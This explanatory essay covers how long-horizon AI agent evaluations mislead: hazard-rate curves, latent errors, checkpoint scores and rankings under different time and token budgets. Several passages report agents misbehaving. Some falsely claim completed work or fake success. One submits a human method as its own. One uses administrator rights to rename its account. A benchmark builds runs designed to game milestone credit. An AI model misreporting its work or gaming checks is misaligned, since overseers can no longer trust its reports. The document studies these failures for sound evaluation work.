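A lower shape parameter in a Weibull curve means worse results on short tasks and better results on long ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have shown this, since a Weibull curve includes the constant-hazard curve as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

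The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's curve for seven models and worse for seven others, and neither author claimed it was the right one. The two curves nearly coincide for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at 99% the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's, according to Ord. Hamilton warned that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in this data.

### Easy and hard tasks produce the same curve

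Suppose an agent attempts tasks of one, two, three and four hours, and half the tasks of each length are easy and half hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. These chances stay the same throughout a run. The success rate on two-hour tasks is then $0.9^2 = 81\%$ for easy ones and $0.3^2 = 9\%$ for hard ones, which averages 45%.

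| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard in the last hour | Share of successes that are on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% | 90% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% | 99% |

The apparent hazard falls from 40% to 12%, although it doesn't fall for any single task. The hard tasks fail early, so the average increasingly reflects the easy ones. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and three-hour averages has a shape parameter of 0.59, almost exactly the value Ord took as evidence of a falling hazard.

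Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects METR's curve in general. Whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less, some mix of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. Tasks whose hazards rise as the agent works can produce it too. $\beta$ is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an evaluator can check the condition from two published numbers. The four-to-six-fold gap that Kwa and colleagues reported meets it. A Weibull shape below 1 is just as ambiguous. More tasks would make the curve more precise but would not show how the hazard changes within a task.

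METR's tasks do differ in difficulty at a given length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined 26 models and 228 tasks and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. If the time a task takes humans were all that determined the chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%.

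Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Reading the curve as survival over time would therefore suggest that agents hardly ever fail between minute 2 and minute 30. METR also estimates that one in five individual human timings is off by more than a factor of about three. Such errors generally flatten the curve, which makes the hazard appear to fall more than it does.

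### What repeated runs can add

Running each task twice can distinguish the two explanations. In the example, 60% of one-hour runs succeed. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, both runs succeed on $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the easy tasks and $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the hard ones, or 45% overall. If every one-hour task has the same 60% chance of success, both runs succeed on $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of tasks.

Zhao turns this into a general test. Suppose that each task has its own fixed difficulty and that all tasks share the same within-task shape, $k$. The chance that two runs both succeed at length $t$ is then

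$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

With a constant hazard ($k = 1$), two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both one-hour runs succeed equals the chance that the two-hour run succeeds. In the example, both chances are 45%. If the hazard falls during a task, the single run that is as likely to succeed as two one-hour runs is longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

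Zhao applied the test to two overlapping releases of METR's data. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval that included only falling hazards. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading agents included only rising hazards. In the newer release, nine of ten leading agents had a rising hazard in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

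These results assume that repeated runs of a task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the first hour of a three-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao calls the last of these the prefix assumption. If it doesn't hold, a $k$ above 1 may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Success rates at the end of tasks usually aren't enough to test it.

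### When a longer task makes its early steps harder

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with arithmetic problems. Each problem gave a model a starting number and two lists. At every step, the model had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. The 24-step problems were identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step problems.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. Three more experiments with new problems gave the same result. In one of them, gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the problem continued to step 96.

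Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The lists for the 48-step problems added only 144 tokens, far less text than usually causes trouble for models. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a new problem, its error rate fell back to about that of a short problem.

An evaluator who records results at a checkpoint can also test whether risk rises within a run, without the prefix assumption. If the second half of a problem is no riskier than the first, a run should get all 48 steps right at least as often as two separate runs both get the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the share of fully correct runs was about 50 percentage points below that rate, so the second half was riskier on at least some problems. The experiments used two open models doing arithmetic without tools, and the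 effect may be much larger or smaller for agents. But they do show that an agent's record on short tasks can overstate how well it will handle the start of a long one.

### Success by task length in *Beyond pass@1*

Larger studies of ordinary agent work also compare different tasks at different lengths. *Beyond pass@1* sorts 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Every group has 33 tasks each in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds.

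With the simpler scaffold, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones. If these figures formed a survival curve, about 22% of surviving runs would fail between short and medium length, 16% between medium and long, and none after that. The small rise in the average on very long tasks is within the margin of error, but Llama 3.3 70B improved from 37.4% on long tasks to 54.5% on very long ones. Since a survival curve can never rise, the very long tasks must differ from the long ones in more than length.

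The type of task mattered as much as its length. Average partial credit in software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

Several models also changed rank between short and very long tasks:

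| Model | Success on short tasks | Rank | Success on very long tasks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 1 | 66.7% | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 5 | 51.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 6 | 34.3% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 7 | 54.5% | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 73.7% | 8 | 55.6% | 5 |

The margins of error are between 4 and 10 points, so some of these changes may be due to chance. GLM-4.5 Air's first place means little, since the top four models were within two points of each other on short tasks. The comparison between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B is more convincing, because they were one point apart on short tasks and 20 points apart on very long ones.

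*Beyond pass@1* attributes some models' steep declines to errors that cluster within runs. But if the average error rate stays the same, clustering raises the share of runs with no errors, because the errors fall in fewer runs. The study also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. Every task has three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a long task is usually more work, and the early part of a long task can't stand in for a short task here either.

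### What an evaluator can infer from survival so far

Suppose the agent in the earlier example starts a three-hour task, the evaluator doesn't know whether it is easy or hard, and the first hour carries the same risk as a one-hour task. The chance of success is 38% at the start and 63% after an hour without failure. Part of the increase comes from having less work left. The rest comes from the evidence that the task is easy, which now has a 75% chance of being true.

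An evaluator who already knew the task's difficulty would learn much less from seeing the agent get through the first hour. On an easy task, the chance of success rises from 73% to 81% after that hour, and on a hard one from 3% to 9%. In both cases, the whole increase comes from having less work left, because the risk in the next hour is the same as before. Previous runs of the same task by the same agent are therefore often a better guide to the result than how far the current run has got. A curve averaged over all tasks would give GPT-5 roughly even odds on many tasks that it always solves or never solves.

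To measure an agent's chance of finishing a task from a given point, an evaluator needs results from runs of the same task that reached that point. The agent's success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't give its chance of completing the last two hours of a three-hour task. Those hours may be harder, and the agent starts them with a long record of its earlier steps and whatever state those steps created. Even if success rates level off on longer tasks, an evaluator can't assume that a run becomes less likely to fail as it continues.

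This also assumes that the evaluator can tell which runs have survived. In the example, 40 of every 100 runs have failed by the end of the first hour. If the evaluator's checks catch only half of those failures, 80 runs appear to have survived, but only 38 of them will succeed. A run that appears to have survived then has a 47% chance of success, not 63%.

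## Why a run can score well midway and already be lost

A run that has already failed can still score well midway if the error is latent, meaning that it is present in the run's state but no check has revealed it. In the climate pipeline, an agent that misreads a date format at step 10 can still pass a check at step 30 that only tests whether an output file exists. Researchers who have traced failed runs typically find that the decisive error came early.

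### Two agents and twenty stages

Suppose a task has 20 stages, each building on the one before, and each stage ends with a check whose result the agent can see. Agent A passes 99% of these checks on the first attempt and agent B passes 95%. Both agents fix any problem a check reveals before they go on, so a failed check delays the agent but does no lasting damage. However, in 5% of A's stages and 2% of B's, regardless of the check's result, the agent makes an error that the check doesn't detect and that the agent never fixes. One such error makes the final result wrong.

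The share of checks passed is an average over stages, so it doesn't depend on the length of the task, but the chance that the work is still sound is a product, so it shrinks with every stage. After $n$ stages, that chance is $0.95^n$ for A and $0.98^n$ for B.

| Stages completed | Checks passed by A | Checks passed by B | A's runs still sound | B's runs still sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
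| 5 | 99% | 95% | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 36% | 67% |

A finishes with sound work only about half as often as B, but it scores better at the halfway point. By then, A has passed every check at the first attempt in 90% of its runs, compared with 60% for B. However, 40% of A's runs already contain an error that will make them fail, compared with 18% of B's. Scoring more runs at the halfway point would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

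The ranking reverses because the agents repair the errors they can see. If they didn't, a failed check would also be fatal. A would then finish with sound work 29% of the time ($0.99^{20} \times 0.95^{20}$) and B 24%, so the checklist would be right to favour A. As agents get better at fixing the errors that checks catch, their final results depend more on the undetected ones.

### Checks that pass on wrong work

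Many checks test the form of the work, such as whether a file exists, a program runs or a table has the right columns. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of a database agent that builds an early table without filtering out deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the results are too high. The queries still run and return numbers in the expected format, so checks for those things would pass.

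A check can also be accurate but cover only part of the task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". But the tests checked only the code, and the pull request never received the update because it was linked to a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the project.

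Reading individual steps often doesn't reveal that a run is failing either. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which human annotators had marked mistakes, judging each step by what the agent knew at the time. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct on its own. This is partly because agents rarely make a mistake straight after a correct step (3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in terminal tasks). A judge model that reads only the latest few steps will therefore find nothing wrong in many failing runs.

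Agents seem much more likely to recover from a mistake when checks test the substance of their work. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs. Software agents usually overlooked their mistakes, but failing tests revealed them. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

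### Easy stages at the start

A halfway score also misleads if the hard work comes last. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of passing each of the first ten stages and a 90% chance of passing each of the last ten, and a run succeeds only if the agent passes every stage. The agent gets through the first half in 90% of runs. An evaluator who expects the second half to go equally well would predict that 82% of runs succeed, but only 32% do.

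Results from real tasks can suggest this pattern when the cause is different. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. The agents worked through the goals in order, building on their own code. The goals they met completely were mostly early ones. Those goals might have been easier, or errors in the agents' earlier code might have hurt their work on later ones. When agents started each goal from correct code, they scored well in every project and kept earning credit at a nearly steady rate through the sequence, which points to inherited errors rather than easier early goals.

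An evaluator can separate the two explanations only by measuring the later stages from a correct starting point. The damage from an undetected error also depends on whether later steps build on earlier ones. *Benchmarking the Residual* contrasts a hundred independent renaming jobs with a change that has to pass through a database's structure, its storage code, its interface and finally the programs that use it. An undetected error halfway through the database change can spoil everything that follows, while one in the renaming spoils a single name.

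### Later work that breaks earlier work

A checklist usually gives credit when a stage passes, but the agent can undo that stage later. Deng and colleagues measured new work and damage separately. Recall is the share of tests for new features that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests the agent fixed with those it broke:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed}+1}{\text{fixed}+\text{broken}+1}$$

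The average goal has about 17 tests for new features and 6,200 for features that already work. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 30 old ones has a recall of 100% and a precision of $18/48$, or 38%.

As agents worked through the goals, their cumulative recall grew almost linearly, while precision levelled off. They could still add features, but they increasingly damaged existing ones. Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's coding scaffold, averaged 56% recall and 38% precision, and fully met only 12% of goals. A progress score that counted only new features would have missed most of the problem.

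A score that gives credit for past milestones can hide even a complete reversal. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) compares pairs of runs that end with exactly the same real progress, one honest and the other designed to collect extra credit. A rule that rewards any milestone reached at any time scored the dishonest run higher in 10 of 15 pairs and detected none of the 14 cases in which a run reached a milestone and then reversed it. Because the researchers built these runs to exploit the rule, the results don't show how often agents reverse their own work by accident.

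Grading the current state avoids giving credit for work that no longer exists, but a single checkpoint can't show damage the agent hasn't done yet. Li and colleagues point out that repeated checkpoints can show whether a run is losing progress.

### Progress that exists only in the report

A mid-run score that relies on the agent's own account can rise without any change in the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with database records in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps. Among agents designed to announce when they had finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Some agents had only looked up information and changed nothing.

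A judge model that reads the same account is a poor safeguard. The judges in that study tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, and in AppWorld they also rated long, complicated sequences of actions more favourably. A judge rating an unfinished run could make the same mistake with a confident progress report.

The errors in such reports often concern unfinished work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 69% of the misleading claims overstated what the agent had achieved, and the most common kind of overstatement was claiming that incomplete work was complete. The problem persists in newer models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems found in coding work, and that Anthropic tests its Claude 5 models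 for false claims of completion.

### Correct starting points that hide the agent's own errors

Evaluators can test a late stage without running the earlier ones by preparing a correct state and starting the agent there. *EvoArena* (2026) does this in its software tasks. After grading each step, it replaces the agent's code with the reference solution so that failures at one step don't affect the next.

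In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's earlier fixes affect its later ones. They assembled 100 chains of related bugs from Python projects, mostly three bugs long, and had seven models fix the bugs in order. On average, models fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from code with all the earlier bugs correctly fixed, and 36.5% when they continued from their own code.

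| Model and starting point | First bug fixed | Second bug fixed | Third bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correct code | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own code | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

The two conditions are identical at the first bug, so their results differ there only by chance. The later bugs are slightly easier than the first when the agent starts from correct code, so their difficulty can't explain the decline. Letting agents keep their earlier conversation barely helped (36.9%), which suggests that the decline came mostly from the state of the code rather than from what the agents had forgotten.

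With the simplest of three ways of managing the agent's context, models failed to fix 663 later bugs when working from their own code. They fixed 318 of those bugs (48%) when starting from correct code. Some of that difference is probably chance, because an agent can fix a bug once and fail the next time. In 40% of the 318 cases, the agent's attempt broke something that had worked before.

Where the researchers could trace the problem to one file, the earlier fix had usually done too little. In one chain, the correct fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. The missing changes were a latent error that made a later test fail, even though the agent had edited the right file correctly.

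Deng and colleagues found an even larger gap. Agents scored over 80% when each goal started from correct code, but at most 38% when they built on their own code. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Full runs also succeed less often simply because every stage has to succeed. To allow for this, *Benchmarking the Residual* proposes multiplying the success rates measured from correct starting points and comparing the product with the success rate of full runs:

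$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the expected rate for all four is $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. If only 10% of full runs succeed, $\Gamma$ is 1.41, meaning the separate tests predicted about four times as many successes as occurred. A value near zero means the separate tests predicted the full result well. A negative value means full runs did better than expected, perhaps because agents recovered from errors, though $\Gamma$ alone can't identify the cause of any mismatch.

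### Failed runs that drop out of the average

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 runs after an hour. Sixty score 0.7 and 40 score 0.2, so the average is 0.50. The 40 weaker runs then crash, and the others make no further progress. If the evaluator averages only the runs still going after two hours, the average rises to 0.70 even though no run improved. If the evaluator also included the crashed runs at their last grades, the average would stay at 0.50.

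Success rates for individual stages have the same problem when they are calculated from full runs, because runs that reach a late stage are more often on easy tasks.

Studies of failed runs can lose data in the same way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planned 5,040 runs of coding agents for *Failure as a Process*, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of technical problems. The researchers excluded these runs and acknowledge that leaving out the ones that timed out may have biased their results. The excluded runs may include some in which the agent got stuck late.

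### How long errors stay hidden

After further filtering, 1,794 runs on 89 terminal tasks remained, of which 1,184 had failed. The runs were collected from May 2025 onward and used seven models from that period, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels. The labels mark the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

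The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at step 12 and the first visible sign at step 16. Within each run, the median gap between the error and the point of no return was only one step, not the five steps you would get by subtracting the medians. Still, 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed the command had worked and started building in the wrong folder. By step 6, it was committed to using that folder. It kept writing pages until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository and got an error. A checklist of finished pages would have shown steady progress throughout.

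The point of no return is a judgement made in hindsight that the agent didn't recover after that point. Only resuming the run many times could test whether it could have recovered. Recognizing the point during a run is much harder. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judged whether they had passed that point, it caught only 18% of those that had. Giving it the task's requirements raised this to 29%, because some errors can't be recognized without knowing the requirements.

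Visible errors are also a poor sign of failure, since they appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But agents reacted to at least one error signal before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. Agents also faked success in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at or after the point of no return, so their reports became less reliable when the evaluator most needed them.

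Wang, Wen and colleagues found that errors also started early in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs for which they report timing, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom came a median of 67% of the run later. They define the symptom as the step that delivers the wrong final output, or the end of the run if no step does, so the 67% doesn't measure how long the error was impossible to notice.

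Of the 95 runs, 72% contained evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did change their plans, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief.

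The agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" illustrates this, although its run comes from a different benchmark than the 95. It had administrator rights and changed the name instead of looking up its colleague. That mistake and the misdirected question both came in roughly the first sixth of the run. A check at a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through would have found the agent waiting for a reply, as is normal after asking a question. Two observations contained evidence of the mistakes, but the agent didn't act on either. Restoring the agent's earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

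The timing figures from the 95 runs are less reliable than those from the coding study. Claude was the only annotator, and no person checked a sample of its work. In the 88 runs where a human had already labeled the decisive step, Claude chose the same step in 40 and an earlier one in 37, partly because it was looking for where the error began rather than the step that settled the result. The runs come from two collections published in 2025, so the agents are at least a year old. In 55% of the longer web-research runs, a content filter crashed the system and the scaffold then printed an answer that no agent had written, so the crash determined when those runs ended rather than the original error.

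A third set of annotations shows how easy it is to mistake a late symptom for the cause. For *TrajAudit* (2026), Wang, Xie and Huo collected 102 failed coding runs, averaging 52 steps, from four agents first published in 2024 and 2025. Two people marked the earliest decisive error in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. When the annotators corrected the marked step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, all 30 succeeded.

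The researchers then tested an automatic diagnostic tool against these labels. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the exact step in 52% of runs. When it was wrong, it chose a later step 81% of the time, by an average of 14.5 steps. Across different models, the tool found only 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those near the middle. A very early error leaves little correct work to compare the rest with. Evaluators who rely on such a tool will tend to think runs stayed healthy longer than they did.

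The researchers kept only runs with exactly one failing test, where a single cause was easiest to identify, so the 102 runs are not typical failures. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where problems built up gradually. Among the runs that did have a first mistake, its position varied widely, so no fixed checkpoint is late enough to reveal every error.

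## Comparing agents at a checkpoint and at the finish

A latent error makes a checkpoint score too high, and unfinished work makes it too low. But if agent A leads agent B by five points at a checkpoint, B finishes ahead only if it gains over five points more than A during the rest of the run. To find out how often that happens, an evaluator needs long runs graded at several points.

### Three-hour runs graded every 30 minutes

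*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, published in October 2026, has such a record for 15 models. Li and colleagues kept the first version's 46 tasks, which include pipeline repairs, games and reproductions of published experiments, and added 31 more. In 30 of the new tasks, called reconstruction tasks, the agent sees six examples of how a scientific or engineering program behaves and must write a program that behaves the same way in three hidden cases. The models' attempts at all 77 tasks produced 1,145 scored runs.

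The average score rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, and many runs contributed to the rise. Of the 693 runs compared, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the 30-minute checkpoint, and 60 reached the 0.95 needed to count as solved only after it. After an hour, 181 runs still gained more than 0.05. Only 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, so checkpoints in this benchmark understated the final score about four times as often as they overstated it.

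Most of the 65 declines were in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a position and an agent can overwrite good output. In 55 of the declines, the score kept falling later in the run, so an evaluator with several checkpoints could usually have noticed the drop.

Agents found 42% of the solutions after the first hour and 21% after the second. Even among runs that never solved their task, every model's average score was higher at three hours than at one.

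The three-hour score is also a kind of checkpoint, because 800 runs used all their time and failed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* reports that in the first version, which had a 90-minute limit, 79% of unsolved runs ended with the agent still working. Some of those agents would have scored higher with more time, so a ranking "at the finish" is always a ranking at a particular time limit.

### How the set-up affects late gains

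Some of the late improvement depends on how the scaffold treats an agent that says it has finished. In version 2.0, a false claim sends the agent back to work, so a failing run can claim to be finished repeatedly, and 92% of claims came from runs that never passed. GPT-6-astra first claimed to be finished after a median of 7 minutes, but its median solution took 24 minutes. If the scaffold had accepted the first claim, it would probably have ended many runs that later succeeded.

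An agent that is sent back also learns that something is still wrong. MiniMax M3 was sent back an average of 58 times per failed run, and GPT-6-astra 24 times. Four slower models, including hy4, often waited 1.5 to 2.5 hours before their first claim and averaged 3 to 14 claims per failed run. An agent working for a user without such a grader would not get these hints, so its late gains might be smaller.

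Scores also depend on whether grading is pass/fail or gives partial credit. On the 30 reconstruction tasks, the same finished work averaged 0.221 with pass/fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Nearly four in five attempts failed, but a reader who saw only 0.653 might think that agents usually came close to succeeding. Pass/fail scores can be useless for comparing weak agents, though. In the first version, 10 of 17 models had no perfect score on any task, so only partial credit could tell them apart.

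### Whether the graders could detect latent errors

These graders were much stricter than checks that only look for an output file. In the first version's tasks, the checks the agent can see carry little weight. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values, added noise and different layouts for time data. An agent that misread a date format would probably fail some of these cases at the first checkpoint, which would lower its early score as well as its final one. This may be why so few early scores turned out too high.

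But a checkpoint grade covers only the work that exists so far, so it can't show whether an early design choice will block a later stage. And because the same grader sets the final score, an error that none of its hidden cases covers inflates both scores. Latent errors may therefore have been common even though they seldom made the score fall. Evaluators with weaker checks can't assume that their mid-run scores will mostly be too low.

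### What a one-hour limit would have changed

GPT-6-astra would have stayed in first place under a one-hour limit, because 34 of the 36 solutions in its checkpoint record came within the first hour. The order further down would have changed a lot, with hy4 dropping from fourth to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th.

First place was less settled on some kinds of task. On the 47 tasks that aren't reconstructions, GPT-6-astra and GPT-5.6-sol both averaged 0.53 after an hour. By three hours, GPT-5.6-sol had reached 0.58 and GPT-6-astra 0.56. GPT-6-astra kept its overall lead because it was much better at reconstruction.

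The two models that would have dropped five places are slow for different reasons. Hy4's steps are slow, while DeepSeek V4 Pro needs a median of 147 steps to solve a task, compared with hy4's 58. If both ran at MiniMax M3's speed of 23 seconds per step, hy4's typical solution would take 22 minutes and DeepSeek V4 Pro's would take 56. With a limit of 100 steps instead of a time limit, hy4 would have lost almost none of its solutions, because it typically completes fewer than 80 steps in three hours, while DeepSeek V4 Pro would have lost more than half.

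Evaluators can remove differences in serving speed by calculating how long each run would have taken at a common speed. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a desktop computer, adds the time spent in the environment to the time the model would take to generate its tokens at 100 per second. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra is faster than Claude Opus because it generates fewer tokens per task (1,579 versus 1,795). The adjusted time is useful for comparing how the models work, but a user waiting for the answer will care more about the real time.

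*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues for measuring the budget in total input and output tokens, since clock time also includes the grader's running time and software delays. A team of agents working in parallel can also use far more computation than a single agent in the same time. But models that use similar numbers of tokens can differ greatly in cost. In Li and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash used 45.5 million tokens per task at an estimated cost of $10, while GPT-6-astra used 39.4 million at a cost of $397.

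### Scores at different token budgets

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *More compute, more capability*, which describes an agent's ability as a curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising where the evaluation stops, the reported score is only a lower bound on the agent's ability.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks needed 50 million. A longer exercise called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

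The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a task takes a person, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI put the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, as AISI had also found in earlier tests, so the estimated trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how fast they were improving.

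The gains from a larger token budget depend heavily on the task and the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind this work, reports that going beyond the largest budgets evaluators usually allow added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points on the same benchmarks. The two results are compatible because evaluators already allow up to about 7 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. On a set of medical questions, extra tokens added almost nothing.

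McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't fall, because each run scores zero until it first reaches its best result and keeps that result from then on. Agents could submit answers repeatedly, and in the cybersecurity tests they learned whether each attempt had succeeded. When the researchers instead counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. On the medical questions, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A curve of best results shows what an agent can achieve when there is a reliable way to pick out its best work, but it can be too optimistic for a user who receives only the final version.

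### When more time changes the leader

METR's RE-Bench (2024) provided an early example of a ranking that depended on the time allowed. It gave AI agents and human experts the same AI research problems. The agents scored higher with two hours, but the experts scored higher with longer budgets. An evaluator who stopped at two hours and assumed the agents would also win with a full day would have been wrong.

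Agents now make much better use of long budgets. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 25 tasks that involved improving the software used to train and run AI systems. Each run lasted 12 or 24 hours. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent's best score improved during the second half. Most of these gains were small, with a median of about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without one.

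In one 24-hour run, Claude Opus 5.5 designed a way to compress the data that a video-generating model keeps in memory. It shrank the data by a factor of 19.86 on average, compared with 6.82 for a method designed by human researchers, and the videos looked better. The run shows an agent using a long budget to beat published human work, but it doesn't repeat RE-Bench's comparison, because no human experts worked on the task under the same time limit. It also shows why mid-run scores need auditing. Early in the run, Claude downloaded part of the human method and submitted it as its own, and a second model that checked submissions rejected it.

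The overall leader also changed in these runs. GPT-6 Astra was ahead after a quarter of the budget, with an average rank score of 84.0 against 79.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. By the halfway point Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models stayed the same at every later point Hu and colleagues checked. Astra's early lead was small and each model attempted each task only once, so chance may have played a part. Individual tasks took longer to settle, with three having a different leader at the halfway point than at the end, and two at the three-quarter point.

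Rankings can change on much shorter tasks too. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested four language models on three sets of reasoning questions, with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The best model changed with the limit on all three sets.

### Similar scores by different paths

Two agents can finish with nearly the same score after very different runs. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models attempt 36 research and engineering tasks three times each, with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652. But Gemini's first graded version scored 84% of its best for that run, while GPT-5.5's scored 45%. After that, GPT-5.5 closed 47% of the gap to a perfect score, and Gemini closed 17%.

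An evaluator who compared first versions would have put Gemini far ahead of GPT-5.5. A comparison at a fixed early time might have given a different result, because Gemini submits less often. *Beyond Final Scores* reports that Gemini averaged 2.5 graded versions per run, against 10.1 for GPT-5.5, and made an average of 7.5 attempts to build the program before each one, against 0.5 for GPT-5.5. At an early checkpoint, an agent like Gemini might have a nearly finished solution that it hasn't submitted yet.

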